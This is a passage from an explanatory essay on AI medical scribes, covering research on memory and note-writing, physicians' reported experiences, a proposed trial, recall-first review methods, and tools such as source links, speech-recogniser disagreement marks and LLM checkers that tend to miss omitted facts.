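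In later experiments, warning students about the memory test made no difference to the effect, which matters here because doctors don't usually write notes to memorise them. In another experiment, students recognised the words they had produced better than those they had read, but producing a word did not help them recognise the cue word on the same card. When given the first word of each pair, students recalled 68% of the second words they had produced and 61% of those they had read, averaged over five rounds.

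In *The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis of 86 studies, Bertsch and colleagues found that people remembered material better when they generated it than when they read it, by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person who generated the material would score higher than about 66% of those who read it. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues later analysed 310 experiments in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*. According to *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, they found an advantage about twice as large when the same people did both tasks as when separate groups did one each. This may be because people who switch between the tasks pay more attention to the items they have to produce and less to those they only have to read.

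It is unclear how far the generation effect applies to a doctor's notes. Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) describe typical tasks in which people complete a word fragment or unscramble an anagram, while a doctor has to turn a long conversation into a judgement about a patient. Later researchers also found the effect with sentences and prose, but it is uncertain whether difficult material weakens it. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* reports that Bertsch and colleagues found larger effects for simple tasks, whereas McCurdy and colleagues found that the size of the effect did not depend on difficulty.

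The doctor has also heard the facts before she writes them down, so writing a note after the visit is closer to the testing effect, the finding that people remember studied material better if they are tested on it than if they study it again. *The effect of testing versus restudy on retention* (2014), another meta-analysis, found a larger benefit when the first test required people to recall the material than when they only had to recognise it. On this evidence, writing a note from memory should help the doctor remember the visit better than reading a draft would, because she has to recall the visit rather than mostly recognise it.

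But the students didn't have to produce words while listening to someone describe chest pain. A doctor who types during a visit may miss part of what the patient says, and typing can't strengthen her memory of what she missed. The laboratory evidence therefore gives more support to writing notes after the visit than to typing them during it.

Some scribe users also still produce much of the content themselves. Several physicians in Toronto found it helpful to summarise the visit aloud at the end so that the scribe would organise the note properly. Summarising required them to select and order the facts, so they may have kept some of the memory benefit without typing.

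### What physicians in Toronto reported

Huang and colleagues studied 17 family physicians in the Greater Toronto Area between September and November 2024. Two researchers shadowed five of them in their clinics for up to four hours each and then interviewed them. The other 12 gave 90-minute online interviews, which began with a demonstration of how they used the scribe before, during and after a visit. The physicians had used six products. Most of the findings come from what they said in interviews.

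| What the physicians described | Number out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Burden of finding and correcting errors | 17 |
| Missing information that nobody had said aloud | 14 |
| Lighter cognitive load | 12 |
| More freedom to let the conversation wander | 11 |
| More active listening | 10 |
| Diminished recall of patients | 5 |
| More attention to patients' nonverbal cues | 2 |

All 12 physicians who described a lighter cognitive load also described the burden of correcting errors. The relief came mostly during the visit and the burden mostly afterwards. One physician called it "such a relief" to finally be able to do one thing at a time. Another had to remember what the scribe had left out and what to delete until there was time to edit the note, and wondered if they would still remember at the end of the day. Physicians who type their own notes can make such changes as soon as they think of them.

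The clearest account of diminished recall came from the physician who watched for notes that looked too short. This physician could usually recall a whole visit within 15 seconds of opening a note from last month, but the scribe's notes didn't have that effect. The physician first wondered whether the layout was the cause, then suggested that taking notes "solidifies things in my brain in a different way". A better template might fix a layout problem, but it can't help if recall depends on having written the note.

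Another physician sometimes found a plausible statement in the draft and could not tell whether the patient had said it or the scribe had invented it, and put the chances at "50/50". Without a recording or a memory of the remark, even a reader careful enough to question the statement has to either keep a possible fabrication or delete what may be a symptom. People are often better at recognising their own contributions. In one of Slamecka and Graf's experiments, students correctly identified whether they had produced or read a word 74% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A doctor who wrote the whole note at least knows that software didn't invent any of it.

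The five reports of diminished recall are hard to interpret. Memory is not among the standard interview topics that Huang and colleagues list, so some of the other 12 physicians may have had the same problem without mentioning it. But nobody compared the physicians' recall with a recording of the visit, and people can misjudge their own memory. Twelve of the 17 had used a scribe for less than six months, so some may not yet have been used to the layout of the scribe's notes. Dislike of scribes is less likely to explain the complaints in general, since 14 of the 17 were satisfied with theirs.

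The products have probably improved since 2024, so current drafts may need fewer corrections. More accurate drafts would reduce the burden that all 17 physicians described, but they would not restore any memory benefit the physicians got from writing notes themselves.

### How weaker recall could weaken review

These accounts suggest a loop. Doctors need to remember a visit to review the draft note, and giving up note-writing may weaken that memory. A doctor who remembers less will miss more errors in the draft, and at the next visit she will rely more on the signed note, including those errors.

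Doctors who use AI scribes may remember less and therefore miss more errors, but this is still a hypothesis. Five physicians reported weaker recall, and the laboratory work makes their explanation plausible, but none of these studies measured either effect. The hypothesis differs from automation bias because it would apply even to a doctor who distrusts the scribe and reads every line.

The worked example in the previous section gives a rough idea of how much recall and attention might matter. There, the doctor notices 60% of the serious errors in the passages she checks and signs about 3.1 faulty notes a week. If weaker recall reduced the 60% to 50%, she would sign about 3.4. If she listened better and noticed 70%, she would sign about 2.7. A change of ten percentage points therefore means roughly one more or one fewer serious error every three weeks. That is a small difference for one doctor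 but a large one across a health system with thousands of scribe users.

The loop would not affect every kind of error. A doctor doesn't need to remember the visit to notice an impossible temperature, and she may know a long-standing patient well enough to correct a draft even if she recalls little of the visit. One Toronto physician discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer, and the draft didn't mention the cancer, presumably because both of them already knew about it. The physician easily noticed the omission, but a locum meeting the patient for the first time would find it much harder to spot.

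The loop would matter most for details that came up once in the visit and nowhere else, such as a tablet the patient had stopped taking or a side effect mentioned on the way out.

### More attention, less load and more detail

The evidence in favor of scribes comes from larger numbers of clinicians. Duggan and colleagues surveyed 46 clinicians in 17 specialties before they started using DAX Copilot, and 37 of them again after five weeks of use. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with feeling distracted by documentation while talking with patients fell from 5.67 to 2.27, and average agreement with feeling mentally overloaded by keeping up with patients and documentation at once fell from 5.72 to 2.32. For each statement, at least 30 clinicians moved from agreeing or being neutral to disagreeing.

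These are very large changes, but the clinicians had volunteered and were optimistic beforehand, and there was no comparison group. When asked whether they would recommend the scribe, 13 were enthusiastic and 13 were not, so their reports of better attention are unlikely to reflect only general enthusiasm for it. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* describes similar results from physicians and psychologists, 66% of whom reported less fatigue.

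Better attention could strengthen the doctor's memory, because a doctor who isn't typing can take in more of what the patient says. She can also notice things that aren't in the recording. A Toronto physician described noticing, without having to ask, that a patient was breathing fast or guarding part of the body.

Scribes also record details that clinicians would have forgotten. The Penn clinicians agreed more strongly that they could record as much detail as they wanted, with the average rating rising from 3.28 to 4.84. Some said the drafts helped them recall visits in more detail than they would have captured themselves. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* also found that AI notes were more thorough than the clinicians' own.

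Busy hospital doctors may have even more to gain. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, interviewed ten first-year doctors in Ireland after they had tried a scribe on simulated orthopaedic ward rounds. In normal work, these doctors often write up the round hours later, between interruptions. One said it is very hard to document the specific risks of an operation afterwards, and another said they might write down a patient's warning score but miss their mobility. A doctor with impaired hearing described the scribe as "another set of ears". Without a draft, these doctors often write the note late and from poor memory, and errors in the draft have to be weighed against that.

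Intensive care staff expected similar benefits. Jalilian and colleagues interviewed 52 of them in Los Angeles, including 18 senior physicians, ten trainees and nine nurses, after showing them a scribe. One interviewee expected to be able to follow the discussion without "having to frantically jot down notes". Even the physician who said that writing crystallised their thinking expected scribes to document rounds more thoroughly. But the hospital had not yet introduced scribes in intensive care, so these were predictions.

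Once someone has checked a note, doctors can rely on it instead of remembering the visit. A Penn clinician said that using the scribe "allows me to not rely on my memory", and counted this as a considerable relief. But a doctor reviewing a draft may have little except her memory to check it against. Another clinician in the same survey found that the drafted history was sometimes so inaccurate that it needed correcting almost immediately, while the visit was still fresh.

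Duggan and colleagues warn that clinicians who work from drafts may have fewer opportunities to reflect while writing and to catch missed diagnoses or treatments. They didn't measure this, and the pilot was too short to show much about it. The notes also became about a fifth longer, so a clinician who relies on the note to recall the last visit has more to read.

### Trainees and human scribes

A medical student may never learn to put a case together if a scribe writes the notes from the start, whereas an experienced doctor who stops writing notes already knows how. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* (Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman, 2026) argues that writing makes trainees bring together what they have gathered, list the possible diagnoses and form a plan. If they don't write the notes, they might collect the facts and read a reasonable conclusion without learning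 how to get from one to the other.

Shafazand and colleagues found no published studies of how scribes affect students' early documentation and reasoning skills. There are small pilot studies with residents, but these report on satisfaction, burnout and time. The concern about reasoning therefore rests on educational theory. The authors also see possible benefits, such as more attention to taking a history and examining the patient, and useful discussions when students compare an AI draft with a note they wrote themselves. (One of the affiliations listed on the paper is Suki, the scribe vendor.)

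They recommend that students write their own notes by default and see AI drafts only after showing that they can manage without them. Residents would form their own assessment and plan before looking at the draft, and would see some patients without AI. These rules are cautious, and trainees would lose some of the time that scribes save. Nobody has yet tested whether the rules protect reasoning, but students have more to lose than experienced doctors if AI drafts do weaken it.

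Junior doctors may not see it this way, because much of their documentation feels like clerical work. At the hospital in Bracken and colleagues' study, first-year doctors write all the daily ward notes and discharge summaries. One suggested that a single doctor could check and print the scribe's notes for everybody while the others did urgent jobs. This would be efficient, but rounds there sometimes split between wards, so the doctor checking might have missed some of the conversations. For those, the doctor could judge whether the draft was plausible but would have no memory to compare it with. The juniors who no longer wrote or checked notes would also lose a chance to work out why their seniors had chosen a plan.

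Doctors have handed note-writing to human scribes for years, so the same loss of memory might have appeared there, but the research that Huang and colleagues discuss doesn't show whether it did. They cite a 2016 study by Yan and colleagues of what physicians, scribes and patients thought of scribes in primary care. It found that physicians had to maintain rapport with the patient while attending to the scribe's needs, which concerns the conversation rather than the doctor's memory of it. Human scribes would also be an imperfect comparison, because a scribe in the room can ask which knee the doctor meant, and the doctor can later check a doubtful sentence against the scribe's memory.

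### An experiment that would test the loop

A scribe lets doctors listen without typing and also means they don't write the note. A good experiment would have to separate the effects of these two changes, which it could do with three conditions but not by comparing scribe users with other doctors.

| Condition | During the visit | After the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual notes | The doctor takes notes as usual | The doctor finishes the note |
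| Listen and write | The doctor listens without typing | The doctor writes the note without a draft |
| Listen and review | The doctor listens without typing | The doctor corrects and signs the scribe's draft |

Researchers would record every visit, with the patient's consent, and use the recordings to prepare questions. The doctor would answer ten questions about the visit, without seeing the note, that evening and again just before the patient's next appointment. Some questions would be about details mentioned only once, and others would describe plausible things that never happened, to test whether the doctor could recognise a fabrication.

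Comparing the second and third conditions would show what writing adds to memory. Comparing the first and third would show the overall effect of using a scribe, including any gain from better attention. For example, if doctors remembered most in the second condition and least in the first, it would mean that writing helps memory but that the distraction of typing during the visit outweighs the benefit.

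The experiment should also measure how well doctors review drafts. After some of the visits, doctors in all three conditions would correct a practice draft containing planted errors and omissions. The practice drafts would never enter the patient's chart. Doctors in the first two conditions would already have written their own note, so researchers could see whether writing a note helped them find more errors. Without this test, a trial could show that doctors remember less, but not whether remembering less makes them worse reviewers.

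Each doctor should spend several weeks in each condition, in random order. If doctors switched conditions from one patient to the next, they might try harder on the visits they had to write up and pay less attention to the others, as people may do in the word experiments. The results would then exaggerate the effect of using a scribe for every patient. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a five-month within-clinician observational study at Singapore General Hospital, so researchers can compare clinicians with themselves in working clinics.

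The trial would not need to be very large. Forty doctors would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about seven percentage points between two conditions in the share of questions answered correctly. This assumes that the difference varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess. Detecting a change in the number of errors caught would probably take more doctors or more test drafts, because each draft could contain only a few errors and still be realistic.

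Two additions would test the other things the Toronto physician described. Researchers could use the recordings to count how often doctors in each condition forgot a standard question. They could also time how long doctors took to reconstruct an earlier visit from its signed note, and time colleagues who had never met the patient doing the same. If the colleagues were also slower with the scribe's notes, the layout would be at least part of the cause. If only the treating doctors were slower, the cause would more likely be that they hadn't written the notes themselves.

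## Comparing the draft with the clinician's own recall

Before opening the draft, a doctor using recall comparison states a few key facts about the visit: the problem, her assessment, any medication changes, allergies and the follow-up. She then reads the draft and checks each difference against the transcript or recording. Doctors who check a draft from memory usually read it first and then ask themselves whether it sounds right.

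Unlike a general duty to review, comparing the draft with her own recall gives the clinician a reason to open the transcript at a particular place. No published study appears to have tested this method on AI scribe notes, so the case for it depends on what the comparison can reveal and on experiments with other tasks.

### One consultation, four cases

Suppose a man with high blood pressure comes in with swollen ankles. His doctor blames his amlodipine tablets, replaces them with 50 mg of losartan and asks for a blood test in two weeks to check his kidneys. She says she will order an ultrasound of his leg veins if the swelling lasts another month. The man mentions that penicillin once gave him a rash, that a statin made his muscles ache, and that he takes ibuprofen most days for a sore knee.

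After the patient leaves and before she opens the draft, the clinician types: "Ankle swelling, probably amlodipine. Stop it, start losartan 50 mg. Penicillin rash. Bloods in two weeks."

| Where the fact appears | Fact | What happened in the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and draft | Losartan 50 mg replaces amlodipine | The doctor said so |
| Recall only | Penicillin rash | The patient mentioned it and the draft omits it |
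| Draft only | Muscle pain from a statin | The patient mentioned it and the doctor forgot |
| Draft only | Ultrasound ordered | The doctor only said she might order one |
| Neither | Ibuprofen most days | The patient mentioned it, but the doctor forgot and the draft omits it |

Facts that appear in both the draft and the doctor's memory are usually right, and she can move on. But both come from the same conversation, so they can share an error. If the patient misnamed one of his tablets, the wrong name would appear in both.

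If a clinician recalls a fact, such as a rash, but can't find it in the draft, the draft has probably omitted it. Catching omissions is the main attraction of this method, because they are hard to notice by reading the draft alone. She should still check the transcript before adding the rash, since she might be thinking of the previous patient.

Facts that appear only in the draft may be fabrications, distortions or things the doctor has forgotten. Here the transcript confirms the muscle pain and shows that the ultrasound was conditional. If she trusted only her memory, she would delete both and lose a true fact, but trusting only the draft might leave the patient waiting for an appointment that nobody had booked. The transcript can also settle cases where her memory and the draft differ on a fact, such as whether a blood test is due in two weeks or two months.

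The ibuprofen is missing from both lists, so comparing them shows no difference and gives the doctor no reason to look for it. She would find it only by going back to the source. Yet the remark about it may be the most important of the visit, because ibuprofen can itself cause swollen ankles and raise blood pressure, and taking it with losartan can damage the kidneys.

Software could do some of that work. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) describes a method that maps the concepts in the transcript, checks the draft for missing ones and directs the scribe to add them. It doesn't depend on the doctor's memory, so it might well catch the ibuprofen, but it couldn't catch a swelling that she saw, never mentioned and then forgot, because the transcript wouldn't include it.

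A clinic could roughly estimate how many key facts are missing from both the clinician's recall and the AI draft. Suppose that over 100 visits, 400 true key facts appear in both, 40 only in recall and 60 only in the draft. If clinicians and the AI missed facts independently, about six more would be missing from both (40 × 60 ÷ 400). The real number is probably higher, because a remark made in passing is easy for both to miss.

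A doctor who states five facts and then opens a 400-word draft will find that most of its sentences are "draft only", and she can't look them all up. She should therefore compare the draft with her recall only under the headings she has covered, check any drug, allergy or diagnosis there that she didn't mention, and read the rest as usual.

### Why the doctor should recall the visit first

Reading an account of an event can change what people remember of it. In a typical experiment, people watch a film, read a summary that contains some false details and then answer questions about the film. Some report the false details, an error psychologists call the misinformation effect. According to *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, even an accurate account can lead people to believe they remember details they have only read. A doctor who reads the draft before trying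 to recall the visit may feel sure she remembers ordering an ultrasound when she only remembers reading about it.

People can accept a false account as their own. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) showed 54 people a short film of a kidnapping and asked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it. One experimenter secretly used stickers to change three of each person's answers, and a second then asked them to explain the altered answers. Most participants missed at least some of the changes, and most of those who missed them later remembered the film in line with the altered answers. An AI scribe writes a note as if the doctor had written it, so she may be similarly unguarded, although she knows that software drafted it.

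Stille and colleagues also review earlier findings that the misinformation effect is stronger when people trust the source, when the detail is peripheral and when more time has passed since the event. All three conditions hold when a doctor who trusts her scribe reviews a passing remark in the evening. Language models can distort memory too. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes an experiment that used simulated witness interviews and tested people again a week later.

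However, recalling an event before reading false information about it can make witnesses more suggestible, a result that *Telling a good story* describes as unexpected. In *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* (Thomas, Gordon and colleagues, 2017), students watched a 42-minute television episode. Some then answered 33 questions about it while others played Tetris, and all of them then read a summary with 11 false details. On a test immediately afterwards, the students who had answered the questions reported 34% of the false details, compared with 23% for the Tetris players.

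The likely reason is that the questions drew their attention to those details in the summary, so they learned the false versions better. When another group of students took the final test two days later, recalling first no longer increased the number of false details they reported. It also improved their accuracy, with 60% of answers correct compared with 46% without it. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a warning about the summary removed the harm, but also one in which the harm persisted for a week.

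These results are a reason for clinicians to write down what they recall. The students had to answer from memory, without seeing their first answers. A doctor who has typed "two weeks" can see that the draft has "two months", even if she has begun to believe the draft, but she might not notice if she had only thought "two weeks". The software should therefore display her statement beside the draft.

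### Committing to an answer before seeing the machine's

Asking for the doctor's recall first is an example of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people at the moment of a decision so that they think it through. Other examples are checklists and a compulsory pause before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about a quarter of the time. Some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others, in the forcing designs, had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

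When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient in 8% of cases. People in the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and chose correctly in 27% of cases. People without any AI chose correctly in 49% of cases, so forcing reduced the harm from bad suggestions but didn't remove it. Over all the questions, including those the AI got right, forcing made almost no difference. The three forcing designs performed about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a simple delay.

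With the forcing designs, fewer people followed the AI's wrong suggestions, but they liked these designs less. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated the designs as more complex, and that the more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns writing with AI, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

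Professionals may respond differently from paid participants who looked at meals. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings each X-ray showed. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight had to record their own first. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

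Those who answered first were less swayed by the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so their overall accuracy was about the same (90%, against 91%). They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers and rated the AI as less useful. The AI alone was 94% accurate, so they would often have done better to follow it. The study is small, but it suggests that committing to an answer first can make people less likely to trust the AI too much and more likely to trust themselves too much.

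Unlike these radiologists, a clinician using an AI scribe can usually look up what the patient said, so she should use the transcript to settle differences between the draft and her recall. If she had kept her own version each time, she would have deleted the true report of muscle pain.

The randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gives less support for having doctors form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In the trial, 70 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

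But the AI did better on these cases than physicians working without it, who averaged 75%, so its influence usually helped. A scribe's draft is less likely to improve on the doctor's own memory of whether they ordered an ultrasound. Whether the doctor or the AI answers first may therefore matter more in some tasks than in others, and nobody has measured how it affects note review.

Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the physicians' answers influenced the AI, even though it had been told to analyse each case independently before considering them. An AI scribe that received the doctor's recall before writing the draft might be influenced too, and its agreement with her would then be weak evidence that the note is accurate. The software should therefore finish the draft before it has access to her recall.

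### What the Yale student study can show

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026) describes a May 2025 exam at Yale in which all 104 first-year medical students wrote a whole note before seeing the scribe's, a more demanding task than comparing the scribe's draft with their own recall. Each student interviewed and examined actors playing patients, then had 48 hours to write up one case. They could use any resources they liked, so their "human-only" notes were written without seeing the scribe's version, but not necessarily without any help from AI.

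Abridge's AI scribe wrote notes from the exam recordings. After submitting their own notes, 47 student volunteers received the AI note for the same case and had another 48 hours to write a "hybrid" note by changing their original as they saw fit. Eight trained fourth-year students scored the notes on ten elements, each from 0 to 100. The same rater scored both of a volunteer's notes without knowing that they were a pair.

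| Element of the note | Average score, student's own note | Average score, hybrid note | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 69.1 | 59.6 | 0.05 |
| History of present illness | 87.5 | 87.8 | 0.86 |
| Adverse drug reactions | 90.8 | 86.5 | 0.17 |
| Assessment | 79.3 | 78.7 | 0.97 |
| Plan of care | 81.9 | 76.6 | 0.26 |

Quality barely changed. The clearest difference was in the chief complaint, the line that gives the reason for the visit. The number of students with a fully acceptable one fell from 21 to 16, and the number with an unacceptable one rose from 3 to 7. Full marks required the duration of symptoms, which only 8 of the 47 AI notes included in that line. Some students probably replaced their own wording with the scribe's shorter version.

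The fall could still be due to chance. With ten independent comparisons and no real effect, the probability of at least one P value of 0.05 or lower would be about 40%, and the researchers did not adjust for this. Chance may also explain why 9 of the 12 students with the weakest original notes improved while 8 of the 12 with the strongest got worse, since extreme scores tend to move towards the average when people are tested again.

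Talwalkar suggests that having to form their own judgement before seeing the AI note protected the students' clinical reasoning. That is plausible, but the study can't show it because no group saw the AI note first. Such a group might have produced equally good notes. The 57 students who wrote only their own notes never saw an AI note, so they can't provide the missing comparison.

The scores may also have stayed stable because most students already had high marks and a finished note, which they could leave almost unchanged. The scoring form measures whether each element is acceptable, not how many of the scribe's errors the students caught. If the fall in the chief complaint score is real, it suggests that writing first gave incomplete protection. The paper calls for randomised trials comparing students who write first with students who see the AI note first. Such a trial would provide better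 evidence about review if the AI notes contained known errors.

### Lighter versions

A practising doctor who wrote the whole note before reading the AI draft would have little use for a scribe, so a workable method has to require less than a full note.

A doctor can summarise the visit aloud before the patient leaves, as some of the Toronto physicians do. Huang and colleagues report that these physicians thought the summary also helped patients understand their care. Another possible advantage is that the patient can correct it. When the doctor in the swollen-ankle case lists the man's medicines, he might add that he takes ibuprofen, a fact that would otherwise be missing from both her recall and the draft.

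If the scribe is still recording when the doctor summarizes the visit aloud, her summary becomes part of the recording it drafts from. The draft will probably be more complete, but it may also repeat her mistakes, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. She also can't say everything in front of the patient. The evidence on spoken summaries comes from interviews, and no one has tested whether the summaries help doctors catch errors.

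Another option is for the doctor to write the assessment and plan herself and let the scribe draft the rest. She then has to commit to a diagnosis and to each change of treatment, the parts of the note where her judgement matters most. The scribe in the Inova emergency departments left medical decision-making to the clinicians, but the study there measured time, not errors. The doctor would need to write her part before reading the drafted history to get the benefit of recalling first. She would still have to check the drafted history and allergies, where a penicillin rash could be missing.

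Same-day review is the simplest change. It doesn't make the doctor commit to anything, but she remembers more of the visit that day than the next morning, and the memory research suggests she is also harder to mislead then. Reviewing the note right after the visit would be better still, but she would need time between patients, which a midnight deadline wouldn't give her. No trial has compared early with late review of scribe notes.

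Huang and colleagues propose that future AI scribes should help doctors recall the visit and should rank facts by importance, so that doctors can review the most important first. These ideas are also untested.

### Whether the time is worth it

The experiments suggest that answering first need not take much longer, although none of the participants had to search a transcript. The veterinary radiologists who answered first took a median of 152 seconds per image, against 139 for the others, and the average times were almost identical. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, out of about 11 minutes, and this difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was significant.

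For scribe notes, the time this check adds has to be guessed. Suppose a doctor takes 20 seconds to state the key facts and 20 to compare them with the draft, and spends a minute reading the transcript after one visit in three. That averages a minute per visit, or 20 minutes for 20 patients. The time savings reported earlier came to about 16 minutes for the same number of patients, so the check would take about four minutes more than the scribe saves. Some of the comparing would replace reading she should do anyway, so the added time would be somewhat less.

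I think it makes more sense to use recall comparison only for visits in which the doctor changes a drug, makes a new diagnosis or arranges an urgent follow-up. If that applies to eight of the 20 patients, the time needed falls to eight minutes, half of what the scribe saves. She would miss some errors in the other 12 notes, but a wrong detail in a routine check is less likely to hurt anyone.

Doctors would also be more willing to write down what they remember of a visit before reading the draft if they had to do it eight times a day rather than twenty. If a hospital required them to fill in a recall box before every draft, many would soon enter a stock phrase such as "as discussed" instead of recalling the visit.

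## Pointing the reviewer to doubtful passages

A doctor who checks a draft against her own memory still has to decide which sentences to look up. Software can help her choose by marking doubtful passages or linking each sentence to its source in the conversation. These tools may help her find errors she would not have questioned, but she may also skip whatever they leave unmarked.

| Tool | What it works from | What the doctor sees | Where it fails |
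|---|---|---|---|
| Source link | A sentence in the draft, and the transcript or recording | The passage behind the sentence | The passage may not support the sentence |
| Confidence mark | The speech recogniser's score for each word | Underlining on low-scoring words | Confident mistakes stay unmarked |
| Disagreement mark | Transcripts from several speech recognisers | Marks where the transcripts differ | All the recognisers may make the same mistake |
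| Automated checker | The draft and the transcript | A score, a verdict or marks on unsupported sentences | It often overlooks omissions |
| Ranked fact list | Facts from the transcript, graded by clinical importance | Important facts that the draft lacks | Nobody said the fact aloud, or the software graded it too low |

A tool that marks only the note can't show what the note omits. If a draft leaves out a penicillin allergy, every sentence in it may still have a working link, come from clearly heard speech and be fully supported by the transcript. To show the omission, the software has to mark the transcript or list the missing fact separately.

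### Links to the transcript and recording

A source link saves the doctor from searching a twenty-minute transcript for one remark about a dose. But no published experiment appears to have tested source links with clinicians reviewing scribe notes, so it is unknown how often they would open the links or how many more errors they would catch. Vendors promote similar features. *How to flag low-confidence spans in AI meeting transcripts for reviewer QA* (Ghazaryan, 2026), from the speech recognition company Gladia, recommends linking only the low-confidence passages to the audio, but this is advice about meeting transcripts, not evidence about doctors.

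A link can also mislead the reviewer. In the example of the retracted thumb splint described earlier, a link from "Thumb spica applied" would probably open the line where the clinician proposed the splint, but the retraction came in the next line. The software should therefore also show the surrounding conversation. Links also stop working once the organisation deletes the transcript and recording.

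Some doctors may find a link reassuring without opening it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a dermatology study of a language model that cites sources, argues that a visible citation can increase reliance on advice whether or not the source supports it. The evidence is slight, because the analysis of how physicians resisted the model's advice covers 48 decisions, and the researchers rated how well the citations supported the advice instead of varying the support experimentally.

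### Marks on uncertain words

Speech recognisers can give each word a confidence score, and software can underline the words that score below a threshold. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) notes that the scores don't always reflect whether a word is correct, so the software will underline some correct words and miss some wrong ones.

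The scores also cover only the recogniser's transcription. If a doctor clearly says "two tablets" and the language model writes "one tablet" in the note, the error will not lower the scores.

Comparing several speech recognisers is another way to find doubtful words. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* (Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) tested eight of them on 50 clips from medical-education videos on YouTube, totalling just over eight hours. The researchers aligned the eight transcripts word by word, took the most common word at each position and counted how many recognisers had produced it. A biomedical engineer then listened to the clips and wrote corrected transcripts, which the researchers used to count the errors.

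| Recognisers that agreed | Share of all words | Share of these words that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | 71.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 to 6 | 25.8% | 17.2% |
| 3 or fewer | 2.8% | 56.3% |

Disagreement between recognisers tracked error closely, but a reviewer would still have to choose between missing errors and checking many correct words. Marking only the words on which three or fewer recognisers agreed would highlight about 43 words in a ten-minute clip and catch roughly a quarter of the errors. Marking every word on which six or fewer agreed would catch 93.7% of the errors, but it would highlight about 440 words per clip, and only about one in five of those would be wrong.

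With that wider threshold, about 310 of the 4,914 errors would stay unmarked, including 78 (1.6% of all errors) that all eight recognisers shared. Two of the eight were older systems that often differed from the rest, which probably made unanimous mistakes rarer but also caused more correct words to be marked.

These figures are probably optimistic for a clinic. Each clip had one speaker giving a prepared talk, whereas patients mumble and talk over their doctors. The engineer sometimes consulted the consensus transcript, which could have hidden some shared mistakes, and nobody graded the errors by clinical importance. Karbalaie and colleagues didn't test whether people review transcripts better with the marks.

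### Why automated checkers overlook omissions

An automated checker is usually a second language model that reads the transcript and the draft and reports problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the August 2026 companion to their census, Fox and colleagues tested whether such checkers can detect a missing fact.

The researchers needed notes with known omissions. Public datasets pair consultations with notes written by clinicians, but all 98 notes the researchers examined differed materially from their transcripts. They therefore listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to include them, and made copies with a single error each. This produced 500 pairs of notes. The main evaluation used 495 pairs, of which 293 had an omission and 202 had added or altered content.

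Eight versions of a checker scored both notes in each pair, one complete and one flawed. The versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the model gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. They ranked the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered content. When the error was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

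In a clinic, the checker has no complete version of the note to compare with the draft. When judging notes one at a time, the best version of the checker that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two versions that gave yes-or-no verdicts flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but also about 32% of complete notes.

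Rewording the instructions and optimising them automatically didn't solve the problem. The researchers think a language model can check an invented sentence against the transcript, but has nothing specific to check when asked whether anything is missing.

Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues note that physicians in the message experiment by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But reviewing a scribe's note relies more on memory than that task did.

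### Listing the facts first

Performance improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

In the first, one model extracts the facts without seeing the note, another removes weak ones and grades the rest by importance, and a checker then looks for each of about 38 facts in the note. Averaging the results into one score worked badly because a single missing fact hardly changes an average of 38. Flagging a note whenever any critical fact was missing worked better. This caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes, for about 45 cents per note.

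The second is a single long prompt that instructs the model to list and check the facts itself, run with extra computation for reasoning. It caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones, at about 5 cents per note. But it returns only a score, so a doctor who receives a low one has to reread the whole note against the transcript. The series of steps can show her that the note omits a clindamycin allergy.

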